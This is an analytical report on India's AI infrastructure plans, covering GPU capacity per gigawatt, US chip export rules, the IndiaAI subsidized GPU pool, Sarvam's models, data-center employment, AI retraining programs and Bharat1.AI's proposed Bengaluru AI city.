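Sen's estimate of 714,000 GPUs per gigawatt was based on Nvidia's H100, an older chip. Nvidia now sells many of its AI chips in complete racks. A rack of its Blackwell generation holds 72 GPUs and draws about 135 kilowatts, including the power used by its processors, memory and network switches.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Power for all computing equipment | 1,000 MW |
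| Left after 10% for storage and other equipment (assumed) | 900 MW |
| Power per GPU, with its share of the rack | 1.875 kilowatts |
| GPUs that 1 GW can run | 480,000 |

Nvidia's newer Rubin chips draw more power each, so a site full of them would hold fewer.

A site like this would probably cost more than JLL's average. The Indian data center company Yotta plans to install 95,000 Nvidia GPUs in Delhi for $7.5 billion, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race*. That is about $79,000 per GPU, though the budget may include buildings and power equipment. At that price, 480,000 GPUs would cost $38 billion, and $200 billion would buy about 5 GW instead of 8.

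### US export rules

American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, and the US government controls where those companies can sell them, even when the chips are made in Taiwan. In late 2026, companies in India could generally buy them without a US license. The main exception was for data centers that served Chinese customers.

The current rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licenses for sales to several groups of countries, including China and Russia, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand by name, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). India is on neither list. The rule also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Washington stopped enforcing that May. The older rule would have limited most sales to India to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027,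 far too few for even one gigawatt.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a new rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they can't buy at home (BIS, 2026). A data center anywhere in the world now needs licensed chips if it supplies more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit equals about 760 H100s by the US measure of chip performance, and linked data centers count together. India offers a tax holiday to foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide, but the rule largely closes the Chinese part of that market to them.

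The Hindi news site Patrika (2026) argued that the restrictions on Malaysia and Singapore could send some data center business to India. But qualifying companies with American headquarters don't need the new licenses in the five named countries, provided their suppliers report the sales. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can therefore keep equipping sites in Malaysia, so India's advantage is mainly in attracting operators based outside the United States.

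India has also sought political assurances. In June it said Washington had pledged that Indian access to AI would continue after restrictions involving the American AI company Anthropic (Seth, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*, 2026). In November India joined the US and other countries in a pact covering critical minerals, chip design and energy networks (Hindustan Times, *San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). These promises make a sudden cutoff less likely, but Washington has changed its chip rules repeatedly since January 2025 and could do so again.

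### Memory shortages and import taxes

Memory chips were scarce worldwide in 2026. AI processors need large amounts of very fast memory, and SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. As these companies moved production toward AI memory, ordinary server memory also became scarcer and more expensive. The shortage is harder on small Indian cloud companies than on hyperscalers, which can reserve supplies far in advance.

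Customs duty is a smaller problem because India generally charges no basic customs duty on servers and processors under a World Trade Organization agreement. Importers do pay 18% goods and services tax, which businesses can usually recover later. The tax on $20 billion of computers for 1 GW of capacity would be $3.6 billion up front. At 9% interest, financing it would cost $27 million a month until the importer recovered it.

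### What Indian factories can supply

Indian manufacturers have their best opportunity in power and cooling equipment, which costs about $4 billion per gigawatt at JLL's prices. India already has a large electrical equipment industry. According to EconoTimes' *India’s AI Data-Center Push Could Benefit Power and Electronics Suppliers* (2026), Adani has named transformers, power electronics, inverters and cooling equipment as products it might make with local partners, but these possible partnerships are not orders.

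Electronics factories are also starting to supply data centers. In June 2026 the American contract manufacturer Jabil opened a plant in Pune to make data center components. At the opening, Vaishnaw called it "crucial" to make all the major electronic components of AI data centers in India, according to ANI's *AI Data Centres* (2026). Companies can also assemble servers in India, as Google plans to do in Visakhapatnam. But assembly is a small part of a server's value, because GPUs and memory make up most of the price. If assembly added an illustrative 5% to the cost of parts, India would earn about $1 billion on $20 billion of computers.

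India can't yet make the GPUs. The government has approved 12 semiconductor projects with a total investment of ₹1.64 lakh crore (about $17 billion), and three had started commercial production by August, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Most of the projects package and test chips or make older types for cars, appliances and telecom equipment. Open Magazine's *India's $20 Billion Chip Bet Enters Next Phase* reported that the government has approved Semicon 2.0, the second phase of its chip program.

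Indian engineers design chips but depend on factories abroad to make advanced ones. By March 2026, companies in a government design program had sent 16 designs to foreign factories and received seven working chips, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The most advanced used a 12-nanometer process from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, several generations behind the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's AI chips.

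### How the shared pool works

The pool belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the central government's AI program, which has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion). Companies bid an hourly price to supply the pool's GPUs, and winning bidders make their chips available through a government website. Startups, researchers and public institutions apply for time on them. The government does not buy the chips, but it pays part of the bill for approved projects.

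Fourteen companies have won bids to supply the pool, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). They include Yotta, Tata Communications and Reliance's Jio Platforms, so some of the companies planning large private sites are also suppliers. The chips come from the American companies Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the H200, made up 77% of the first 18,693 chips.

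The subsidy is large, although the available prices are from different dates.

| Price per GPU-hour | Average | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bids, after three rounds | ₹115 ($1.21) | ₹140 ($1.47) |
| Subsidized price for users | ₹65 (about $0.70) | ₹92 (about $1.07) |
| Difference | 43% | 34% |

The H100 user price comes from Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*, which reported it in July 2025, and the other user prices come from IANS (2026). At the H100 user price, a startup that rents 64 H100s around the clock for 30 days pays about ₹4.2 million (roughly $45,000), compared with about ₹6.5 million at the bid price.

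The pool has grown slowly since mid-2025, from 34,381 GPUs that July to 38,231 in March 2026. Vaishnaw announced more than 20,000 additional GPUs at the February summit, but the ministry's latest bidding round, in October, was for only 10,000.

The new round shifts the risk of idle chips to the government. An official told Business Standard that the government will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and distribute it to applicants. At the earlier average bid of ₹115 an hour, five years of 10,000 GPUs would cost about ₹5,000 crore ($530 million), almost half the mission's budget. Users' fees would recover part of that, but only for the hours they book, and the chips will be well out of date by the fifth year.

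### Who has used the pool

Government bodies had 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, IANS reported. Startups and small businesses had 76, and universities and researchers had 27. These figures don't measure computing time, and one model developer can use more of it than dozens of small projects combined.

By August the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI. The full pool could supply that many hours in about ten days. The total probably leaves out the largest model developers, because in 2025 the government allotted one startup, Sarvam, about 4,000 H100s for six months, which would come to more than 17 million GPU-hours at full use.

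Actual use is therefore higher than the August total implies, but still low. A senior official told Business Standard in October that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group that month, also describes Indian computing capacity as severely underused at home despite the subsidized rates. The government is likely to encourage the pool's suppliers to sell GPU time to anyone in the world at commercial prices. The companies requested this change to stay profitable until Indian demand grows.

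One large private site would have far more computing power than the government's pool. The pool's GPUs draw about 50 MW, assuming each needs 1.3 kW including its share of the server. The pool has 8% as many GPUs as a modern 1 GW data center, but only roughly 3% of the computing power, because each Blackwell chip in such a data center can do about two and a half times the work of an H100. Yotta's planned site in Delhi would have two and a half times as many GPUs as the whole pool.

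### Sarvam and other Indian models

The government has chosen to support 20 proposals for Indian AI models. Twelve are for large models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, and eight are for small language models. In April 2025 the government chose its first company, Sarvam, to build a model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Sarvam has since released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Other supported developers have released a speech model (Gnani.AI), models for Indian languages (BharatGen) and a video generator (Avataar AI).

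Sarvam trained its models from scratch in India, according to Dhruvaraj's *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (2026). The government was due to receive 1 to 2% of the company in return for subsidized computing, Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported. Vaishnaw told Roy that some Indian models rival widely used ones at certain tasks.

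In November 2026 Sarvam also launched Token Factory, a service that sells access to models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. The models run on computers in India. The service caused an online backlash because Sarvam had become a symbol of India's AI independence, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported that the government denied Sarvam had misused public support, and that the company said its commercial service ran on GPUs it had bought with private money.

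Selling Chinese models does not necessarily make India more dependent on China. The Chinese developers publish the models' weights, the files needed to run them, so Sarvam can keep using its copy of a model even if the developer withdraws it. Customers' data can also stay in India. But the service suggests that Indian customers want models that Sarvam's own can't fully replace.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where Is Its AI Industry?*, blame government policy more than Sarvam. They argue that India has given selected companies access to GPUs without building the wider industry they need. The pool's low use supports their argument, since cheap computing helps only organizations with the staff, data and customers to use it. The government may try to create some demand by asking defense and aerospace organizations to favor Indian models, according to Business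 Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026).

### Who will benefit from the computing

Vaishnaw points to the shared pool to support his promise that AI will "remain widely accessible." Critics such as Apar Gupta worry more about the much larger private sites, where India could provide land and power for computers that foreign companies control.

| Capacity | Main users | Who decides what runs there |
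|---|---|---|
| Reliance's 168 MW site in Jamnagar | Meta's services worldwide | Meta |
| Google's hub in Visakhapatnam | Google's own services and cloud customers | Google |
| Microsoft's and Amazon's data centers | Cloud customers in India and abroad | Microsoft and Amazon |
| Shared pool, subsidized time | Indian public bodies, startups and researchers | The Indian government |

The critics are right about control, because foreign companies will decide how to use most of the new capacity whose tenants are known. The tax holiday doesn't require them to reserve any of it for Indian users. Adani has promised some GPUs to Indian startups and researchers but hasn't said how many.

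Their argument about who uses the computing is weaker. Indians are among the main users of Google's services, and Indian banks, companies and public bodies rent computing from Microsoft and Amazon. Foreign tenants aren't crowding out Indian startups today either, because the government's pool has spare GPUs at about 70 cents an hour.

That could change if Indian demand grows after foreign companies have signed long leases. The government's five-year purchase would protect access to 10,000 GPUs, about 2% of the number in a modern one-gigawatt data center. To guarantee much more, the government would have to buy more GPU time or require large data centers to reserve capacity for Indian users.

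## Jobs and the plan to retrain the workforce

The $200 billion of data centers would need only about 8,000 to 13,000 permanent workers. India's technology industry employs nearly six million people, many of them in software and customer service work that AI can increasingly do. If AI eliminated even 1% of those jobs, the loss would be several times the number of permanent data center jobs. The government's main response is training. Millions of Indians have signed up for short online AI courses, but far fewer have taken courses long enough to prepare them for a new occupation.

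### How many people a data center employs

Data centers employ far more people during construction than in operation. Microsoft (2025) expects three new data centers near Hyderabad to require about 22.4 million hours of construction work, or about 9,300 years of full-time work at 2,400 hours a year, with more than 5,490 jobs at the peak. Once a Microsoft building opens, around 50 people typically work there, in shifts around the clock. Three buildings would therefore employ about 150 people, or one for every 37 construction jobs at the peak.

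Servers need little attention. Permanent staff watch the power and cooling systems, replace failed parts and guard the site. Construction firms hire electricians, pipefitters, carpenters and concrete workers, mostly on contracts that end with the project. For this reason, analysts cited in TelecomLive's *Data centre hiring to rise, permanent jobs limited* expected most of the industry's near-term jobs in India to be temporary.

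State approvals give similar figures for permanent jobs. CtrlS plans to employ about 160 people directly at a 100 MW data center in Rambilli, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP Approves Sify's Rs 15,266-Crore Data Centre Expansion*. Adani's 1 GW project in Odisha should create about 1,000 jobs, Business Standard reported. Another project near Visakhapatnam, costing ₹31,387 crore (about $3.3 billion), would employ up to 1,000, according to Business Standard's *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam* (2026). These forecasts were made before construction, and companies seeking land and incentives have little reason to underestimate jobs.

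The CtrlS and Adani projects work out to between 1 and 1.6 jobs per megawatt. At that rate, the 8 GW that $200 billion would buy at JLL's prices would employ 8,000 to 13,000 people, at a cost of $15 million to $25 million per job.

Offices create far more jobs for the money than data centers do. When Andhra Pradesh approved the CtrlS project, it also approved two small campuses for IT and outsourced office work. Together they would cost ₹220 crore (about $23 million) and employ about 5,000 people. CtrlS would spend ₹2,788 crore (about $290 million) to employ 160. Each rupee invested in the campuses would create almost 400 times as many jobs. But outsourced office work is also much more exposed to AI than a data center electrician's work.

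### Official claims about jobs

Governments and consultants often give much higher figures, because they include construction, suppliers and businesses that serve the workers.

| Project or forecast | Capacity | Jobs | Jobs per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adani, Odisha | 1,000 MW | About 1,000 | 1 |
| CtrlS, Rambilli | 100 MW | About 160 direct | 1.6 |
| Staffing firm's forecast for India by 2030 | 5,000 MW added | Nearly 100,000 skilled | 20 |
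| Property firm's forecast for India by 2030 | 9,030 MW | 433,000 "ecosystem" jobs | 48 |
| Google's hub, state government's claim | About 1,000 MW | 188,220 direct and indirect | 188 |

Google and the consultancy Access Partnership used modeling to estimate that Google's hub in Visakhapatnam would support an average of 188,220 jobs a year from 2028 to 2032, according to TelecomTalk. Analysts usually make such estimates by forecasting a project's spending, then calculating how many jobs that spending would support throughout the economy. A job that lasts all five years is counted in each year's figure, so adding the annual figures together would count it five times.

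Andhra Pradesh's main opposition party, YSRCP, says the agreement for Google's hub indicates only about 200 jobs and doesn't require the companies to create any. That number is low for a gigawatt of capacity and may leave out contractors such as guards and maintenance workers. At the staffing rates in the other approvals, the hub would have 1,000 to 1,600 permanent workers.

The cost of the state's incentives per job depends on which jobs are counted. The Week reported a package of roughly $2.5 billion, which comes to about $13,000 for each job in Google's model, but $1.6 million to $2.5 million for each permanent job at the hub. The state may gain in other ways, but it could create permanent jobs much more cheaply in other industries.

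In August 2026 the state also publicized a forecast of 51,840 jobs from Visakhapatnam's data centers. Only 3,240 would be direct, according to Telangana Today's *Visakhapatnam's data centre boom to create nearly 52,000 jobs* (2026). The other 48,600 are exactly 15 times that number, so the forecaster seems to have applied a simple multiplier.

The state did not name the forecaster, but it was very probably Square Yards, a property company. Telangana Today's *India's data centre pipeline may create 4.33 lakh jobs by 2030* (2026) covered a national forecast that Square Yards had published three days earlier, which included a matching estimate of housing demand in Andhra Pradesh. Both forecasts also assume about 450 square feet of new housing per job. Square Yards benefits when people expect housing demand to rise, and the accounts of its work don't explain why each direct job would create 15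 others.

IANS's *India Data Centre Boom* (2026) reports that the staffing firm NLB Services predicted demand for nearly 100,000 skilled professionals by 2030, as data center capacity grows from 1.5 GW to 6.5 GW. That is 12 to 20 times as many as the project approvals imply. NLB may be counting engineers who design the sites or run cloud services from offices elsewhere. NLB, which as a staffing firm earns money by filling skills shortages, also warned that such a shortage could slow the industry.

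Data centers also create jobs indirectly, for example at factories that make their transformers and at local shops where construction crews spend their wages. But much of the money would pay for imported computers and so support jobs abroad.

### Hiring at India's IT companies

India's technology industry had about 5.8 million workers in the financial year ending in March 2025, according to its trade association, Nasscom. For decades its large companies grew by hiring engineers and billing foreign clients for their time. AI threatens that model because a smaller team can now write and test the same software.

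Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of these companies, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its workforce, mostly in middle and senior grades. Its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, blamed a mismatch between employees' skills and the available work, and denied that AI had made those employees unnecessary. Unions protested, and one claimed the number was closer to 30,000, a figure TCS rejected.

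Hiring recovered somewhat in 2026. The five largest IT companies added 16,055 employees between April and September, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). TCS took on 10,000 recent graduates in the July to September quarter and ended it with 598,056 employees, as Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*. That was still about 15,000 fewer than in June 2025, just before the company announced the cuts.

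HCLTech added 6,450 employees in Q2, its most in any quarter for four years, after cutting its workforce by 3,292 in the previous quarter. Its headcount reached a record 230,339, according to ProKerala's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). Infosys added 4,480 employees in the quarter, but its total was only 551, or 0.2%, higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026).

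These figures don't support claims that AI has already destroyed the industry's jobs, nor do they show a return to its old growth. Part of the increase is seasonal, because many graduates start work between July and September. HCLTech hired 6,136 graduates in that quarter, up from 1,056 the quarter before. Experts cited in *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026) cautioned that the increase did not necessarily mean steady demand had returned.

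AI's effect on IT jobs is hard to separate from other causes. Clients may be spending less on IT, and many multinationals now do the work in their own Indian offices, called global capability centers, instead of buying it from TCS or Infosys. Total headcount also may not show a change in who gets hired. A company that needs fewer junior programmers can recruit fewer graduates without laying anyone off, so the change would not appear in layoff statistics.

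Call centers face a more direct threat, because AI systems can now answer many customers without a human agent. In October 2025 NITI Aayog, the government think tank, estimated that customer service employment could fall from 2–2.5 million in 2023 to 1.8 million in 2031 if India did not adapt. For technology services, which it defined more broadly than Nasscom does, it projected a fall from 7.5–8 million to 6 million. The loss in technology services would be more than 100 times the number of permanent jobs in 8 GW of data centers.

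NITI Aayog thought India could create up to 4 million new jobs within five years if it trained enough people in AI. This is a scenario, not a forecast, but it explains why the government emphasizes training so much.

### The government's training programs

Vaishnaw told Roy in February that the government was expanding AI education through universities, training programs and online platforms to build a large pool of workers who could use it. Several ministries run these programs, and their courses range from half a day to several years.

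The largest program is YUVA AI for All, a free online introduction to AI that anyone can take at their own pace. It lasts 4.5 hours and ends with a government certificate. By July 8, 2026, 8.53 million people had enrolled, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Empowering India's Skill Ecosystem* (2026). The bureau did not report how many had finished.

Schools offer a program called Skilling for AI Readiness, or SOAR, for students from about age 11 to 18. It has three student modules of 15 hours each and a 45-hour course for teachers, according to the Press Information Bureau. Microsoft, HCL Technologies and Nasscom help deliver it. About 230,000 students had enrolled by February 2026, out of well over 200 million schoolchildren in India.

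Universities have added AI to the curriculum, and the government's SWAYAM platform offers more than 110 free AI courses from leading institutes. More than 4.1 million students have enrolled in them. These courses can be demanding, but enrolling takes little commitment, and many people who enroll in free courses never finish.

FutureSkills Prime, run by MeitY and Nasscom, comes closest to a national retraining program for IT workers. It had more than 3.3 million registered users by July 2026. In December 2025 the government told Parliament that 865,000 people had enrolled or trained, including 320,000 in AI and big data, according to Lokmat Times' *8.65 lakh Indians enrolled, trained in various emerging tech including AI* (2025).

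Earlier figures, reported in StartupTalky's *So Far, PMKVY 4.0 has Trained About 20,000 People in AI Courses*, show that of 2.09 million registered users, 896,000 had signed up for a course and 434,000, about a fifth of those registered, had completed one. StartupTalky said all 434,000 had completed AI and data courses, but the number given to Parliament suggests that the total includes other subjects.

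IndiaAI FutureSkills, the training part of the IndiaAI Mission, is for students who want to specialize. It has a budget of ₹883 crore (about $93 million). The government plans to support 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students. So far 288 undergraduates, 145 postgraduates and 228 doctoral students have received fellowships, according to figures compiled by the Indian research institute IMPRI. That is 661 students, or 5% of the target.

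Official statements have obscured this shortfall. The Press Information Bureau (2025) wrote in December that the government "is supporting" all 13,500 students, but 13,500 was the target, not the number of fellowships awarded.

The same program is setting up 570 data and AI labs in smaller cities. The government plans to put 543 of them in industrial training institutes and polytechnics, according to Skill Reporter's *543 AI Labs To Be Established in ITIs and Polytechnics*. The other 27, at a national network of electronics training centers, were operating by July 2025, and about 30 labs had opened by September, according to IMPRI's *IndiaAI Data Labs Network*. Each of the first 27 can receive ₹6.9 million (about $80,000) over three years, Bose (2025) reported in *IndiaAI approves 27 data labs in tier 2 and 3 cities*. At that rate, the full network would cost about ₹3.9 billion, nearly half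 the program's budget. In July 2026 the government still described the 570 labs as under way.

The skill ministry's main program for young people is Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY), the Prime Minister's Skill Development Program. Its fourth phase had trained 2.82 million people by June 2026, in subjects from farming to aviation. StartupTalky reported that about 20,000 had trained for AI roles such as data engineer. The ministry also runs a 320-hour AI course for women at rural colleges, which has reached more than 10,000 students, and a year-long course for AI programming assistants, in which 442 people had enrolled.

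| Program | Course length | People so far |
|---|---|---|
| YUVA AI for All | 4.5 hours | 8.53 million enrolled |
| SOAR | 15 hours per student module | 230,000 enrolled |
| AI Careers for Women | 320 hours | More than 10,000 reached |
| AI programming assistant | 1 year | 442 enrolled |
| IndiaAI fellowships | Part of a degree | 661 students |

The longer courses in these programs have reached far fewer people. A 4.5-hour course can teach an accountant what a chatbot does well and where it makes mistakes, but it can't train a call center worker to be a data engineer. Enrollments across all the programs total more than 13 million, nearly all in free online courses, but that total counts anyone who took several courses more than once.

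The 2026–27 budget added little for workers whose jobs AI might replace. The government's new measures include training for 10,000 tourist guides and 150,000 caregivers, and animation and gaming labs in 15,000 schools. Caregiving may be a sensible choice, since AI is unlikely to replace much of it soon, but it usually pays far less than software engineering.

### What companies have promised

Microsoft has made the largest corporate training promise. In December 2025 it doubled its goal for teaching AI skills in India, from 10 million people to 20 million by 2030. It said it had already trained 5.6 million since January.

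Microsoft's count works out to about half a million people a month, which is realistic only if most of the courses are short or online. It therefore can't be compared with the number of people who qualify as technicians or engineers. It may also overlap with the government's figures, because Microsoft helps deliver SOAR.

That December, Amazon promised to bring AI lessons to 4 million students in government schools by 2030. Like SOAR, this could help children prepare for work, but it would not help adults who lose their jobs in the next few years.

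These companies also benefit from the training, because people who learn AI with Microsoft's software are more likely to use it at work, and customers with trained staff buy more cloud services. The courses can still be good, but the companies have a reason to favor large enrollments over placing people in jobs, which is slower.

### What happened in earlier training programs

India has already tried to train millions of people quickly, through a program called PMKVY. In December 2025 the government's auditor published its review of the program's first three phases, from 2015 to 2022. PMKVY spent ₹9,261 crore, or about ₹8,400 per certificate, and certified 11 million people. Roughly half the certificates were for skills people already had and involved no new training.

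The other 5.61 million people received training meant to make them employable. Of these, 2.32 million, or 41%, found jobs or became self-employed, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025). The rate varied greatly between phases.

| Phase | People certified after training | Found work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
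| First, from 2015 | 1.33 million | 223,000 | 17% |
| Second, from 2016 | 4.04 million | 2.06 million | 51% |
| Third, from 2021 | 245,000 | 33,000 | 13% |

The auditors found that placement rates for state-managed courses ranged from 49% in Assam to 0.7% in Rajasthan. Maharashtra, the state with the most data centers, placed 13%. The ministry blamed the pandemic for the low rates. But in 2022 it had told the agency that ran the program that the main cause was choosing which jobs to train people for without studying what employers needed.

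Even the 41% may be too high. In Kerala the auditors contacted three companies that had supposedly hired 49 trainees. Only five of the trainees had worked there, and the companies said they had not issued the other job letters and pay records. The training firms received part of their payment only after placing trainees, so they had a reason to invent jobs. The state later recovered the money and blacklisted the training firms. The sample is too small to estimate fraud nationally, but it shows that the paperwork was unreliable.

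The auditors also inspected 90 training centers and found four closed, including three of the ten they visited in Bihar. The Wire reported that records for 94.5% of trainees had missing or invalid bank details. Chettri (2025) reports in *PMKVY* that more than 25,000 trainees had no proper name on file and over 6 million had no trainer's ID. These gaps made it hard for the government to check who had attended a course or trace them afterward.

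The ministry has since made changes. The fourth phase requires verified identities, includes practical training with employers, and is supposed to track people for a year after they receive a certificate. A new assessment procedure followed in February 2025. But according to Chettri, the audit also found that more than 100,000 people below the minimum age had received certificates in the fourth phase.

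The ministry also stopped requiring job placement in the fourth phase. This removes the incentive to fake job letters, but it also gives training firms less reason to find trainees real jobs. The government's July 2026 figures for the fourth phase count people trained, not people employed, so it is unclear whether the reforms have improved results.

A placement rate can't show how much a course helped, because some trainees would have found work anyway. Economists measure a course's effect by comparing people who were offered training with similar people who were not. In 2017 David McKenzie of the World Bank reviewed such studies of vocational training in developing countries and found that for every 100 people offered a place, only two or three got a job they would not otherwise have had. Few of those programs taught AI, but the result is a reason to doubt that certificates alone will protect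 many jobs.

### Technicians and experienced engineers

Training is most likely to work for data center technicians, because employers need them and there are few jobs to fill. India's industrial training institutes enrolled 1.47 million students in 2025–26. An electrician's course there takes two years, and graduates would then need some experience with high-voltage equipment, backup power and large cooling systems. If fewer than 1% of one year's students took this path, they could fill every permanent job in 8 GW of data centers. Companies will find it harder to hire experienced supervisors, since a course can't replace years of work at a site.

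The government is already upgrading 1,000 of these institutes with industry partners under PM-SETU, a program that aims to train 2 million young people over five years. The first group to begin work was in Visakhapatnam, which needs electricians and cooling technicians for Google's hub. State governments could require data center developers to take apprentices from such institutes in return for cheap land and tax refunds. The central government already pays a quarter of an apprentice's stipend, up to ₹1,500 (about $16) a month.

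Experienced IT workers are much harder to help. PMKVY was designed mainly for unemployed young people and those who had left school or college, while TCS's 2025 cuts fell mostly on middle and senior staff. A project manager in their forties with a mortgage can't easily spend a year in unpaid classroom training, and a short certificate is unlikely to persuade an employer to match their old salary. Experienced workers are better served by retraining on real projects that use AI while they are still employed.

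Large IT companies can provide that training, but they have less reason to do so if they need fewer people. FutureSkills Prime offers relevant courses, but it doesn't pay people while they study or guarantee them a job afterward. Neither the government nor the companies have published figures on how many experienced workers moved into new jobs after taking AI courses, or what those jobs paid.

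## Bharat1.AI's planned AI city in Bengaluru

Bharat1.AI, a startup that three entrepreneurs founded in Bengaluru in early 2026, wants to build a research campus where thousands of people would work alongside software agents and robots. It plans to use data from their activity to train and test AI. Most of the other projects that companies announced around the February summit would hold many computers and few workers. Bharat1.AI announced its "Humanity-First AI City" on February 17, the day Vaishnaw discussed the $200 billion target with AP. By April, it had an office building that housed more than 25 startups. The rest of the city was still planned, and nearly all the public information about the project comes from the company.

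### The announcement and the people behind it

The first phase is the B1 AI Superpark, a 500,000-square-foot campus in Sarjapur, on the southeastern side of Bengaluru. The company said the campus would host more than 10,000 AI researchers and innovators by the end of 2026, according to IANS's *Bharat1.AI to establish first-ever ‘humanity centric AI City’ in Bengaluru*. Over 36 months, to about February 2029, the project would grow into a larger site where Indian and foreign organizations could test AI systems. The Hans India's *Nvidia Teams Up with Bharat1 to Launch Massive AI Superpark in Bengaluru* describes the later stage as a 70-acre district with nearly four million square feet of research and commercial space for about 25,000 people. Co-founder and chief executive Umakant Soni told Deccan Herald that the project would reach 25,000 researchers "globally", so some of them may work elsewhere.

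Soni has worked in AI for more than 16 years. He co-founded a chatbot company and an AI investment fund called pi Ventures. He and Bharat1.AI co-founder Subhashis Banerjee also co-founded ARTPARK, a nonprofit robotics and AI center that was a joint venture with the Indian Institute of Science and had government funding. The third founder, Sireesh Kupendra, has a background in real estate.

The company named six early research partners, including the private university BITS Pilani, the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Ropar and two groups at IIT Kanpur. The announcement, which IT Voice's *Bharat1.AI Unveils Plan to Build the World’s First Humanity centric AI City* reproduces at length, doesn't specify how many researchers or how much money any partner would contribute.

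Nvidia's role is smaller than some headlines suggested. Firstpost's *Nvidia partners Bharat1 AI to build AI Superpark in Bengaluru* (2026) presented Nvidia as a builder of the campus. According to Entrepreneur India's *Bharat1 AI City to Set Up AI Superpark in Bengaluru* (2026), Nvidia would provide software, computing infrastructure and technical expertise, and bring startups there into Inception, its support program. Inception is free and already had more than 2,000 Indian startups when Nvidia's Unnikrishnan described it in *Start Local, Go Global*. None of these accounts mentions an investment by Nvidia or a number of chips.

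### How the campus would produce and use data

Soni argues that today's language models are very good at some tasks and fail at others, partly because they learned from text and images on the internet. The company wants data from the physical world for AI agents and "physical AI." AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as answering email or doing research. Physical AI means robots, self-driving vehicles and other machines that move among people.

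Bharat1.AI has not published a technical design, but its statements suggest a sequence like this:

1. People work on the campus with their own AI agents, and robots share the buildings with them.
2. Sensors and software record what the people, agents and robots do. The company calls the result "4D data", presumably positions in three dimensions over time.
3. Engineers use the recordings to train a world model, which predicts what will happen next in a place. It might learn, for example, that people leaving an elevator often step into a delivery robot's path.
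4. Developers test a new robot or agent against the model, where a collision does no harm.
5. The robot or agent then tries the same task on the campus, and engineers check its behavior before anyone uses it more widely.

Testing machines this way makes sense, because robots meet situations that their designers did not foresee. But engineers would have to keep some recordings out of the training data, or a system could pass a test because its training data included the answers. An office campus full of engineers is also a narrow sample of Indian life, so a robot that moves safely through its corridors may still fail on a street with children, motorcycles and cattle.

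Soni also wants everyone to have access to AI, an idea he calls Universal Basic Intelligence. In a keynote at a technology conference, described in Entrepreneur India's *TIS 2026* (2026), he imagined a person's AI agent taking a job at a company and earning money for that person.

### Floor space

The company's goal for 2026 would make the Superpark very crowded.

| Stage | Floor area (square feet) | People | Square feet per person |
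|---|---|---|---|
| Superpark, goal for the end of 2026 | 500,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Superpark, full capacity | 500,000 | 7,000–8,000 | 63–71 |
| Whole district | 4 million | 25,000 | 160 |

Fifty square feet (4.6 square meters) is roughly enough for a desk, a chair and a share of the aisle, with almost nothing left for meeting rooms, laboratories or robots. *From Brain Drain To Base Camp* (2026), clickerchoice's repost of an April article by the Indian startup news site Inc42, gives the building's capacity as 7,000 to 8,000 people. If that figure is right, the company could reach its goal of 10,000 only by counting members who come on different days or by adding space.

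The plan for the whole district is more realistic. Buildings of a few stories could provide four million square feet on 70 acres, which is about 1.3 square feet of floor for each square foot of land. The result would be closer to a large office park than to a city, since none of the plans gives a number of homes.

### An exabyte a year

The founders expect the full district to produce about one exabyte of data a year. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes, so each of 25,000 people would account for 40,000 gigabytes a year, or about 110 gigabytes a day. If recording happened only during 250 eight-hour workdays, that would be 20 gigabytes an hour per person, about as much as two high-quality 4K video streams of each person.

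Robots, rather than people, could produce much of this data. Soni spoke of thousands of robots, and about 2,700 that each recorded a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) a day would produce an exabyte in a year. The company has not said how much of the data would come from robots and how much from people, which matters a great deal for privacy.

Storing the data is feasible. At an illustrative $20 per terabyte, disks for a single copy of each year's data would cost $20 million, excluding servers and electricity. Soni said the project could become "like a CERN for AI". CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced in 2023 that its total disk storage had reached one exabyte, which is as much as Bharat1.AI would collect every year. But volume is a poor measure of the data's value, because a thousand hours of video from an empty corridor would be of little use for training a model.

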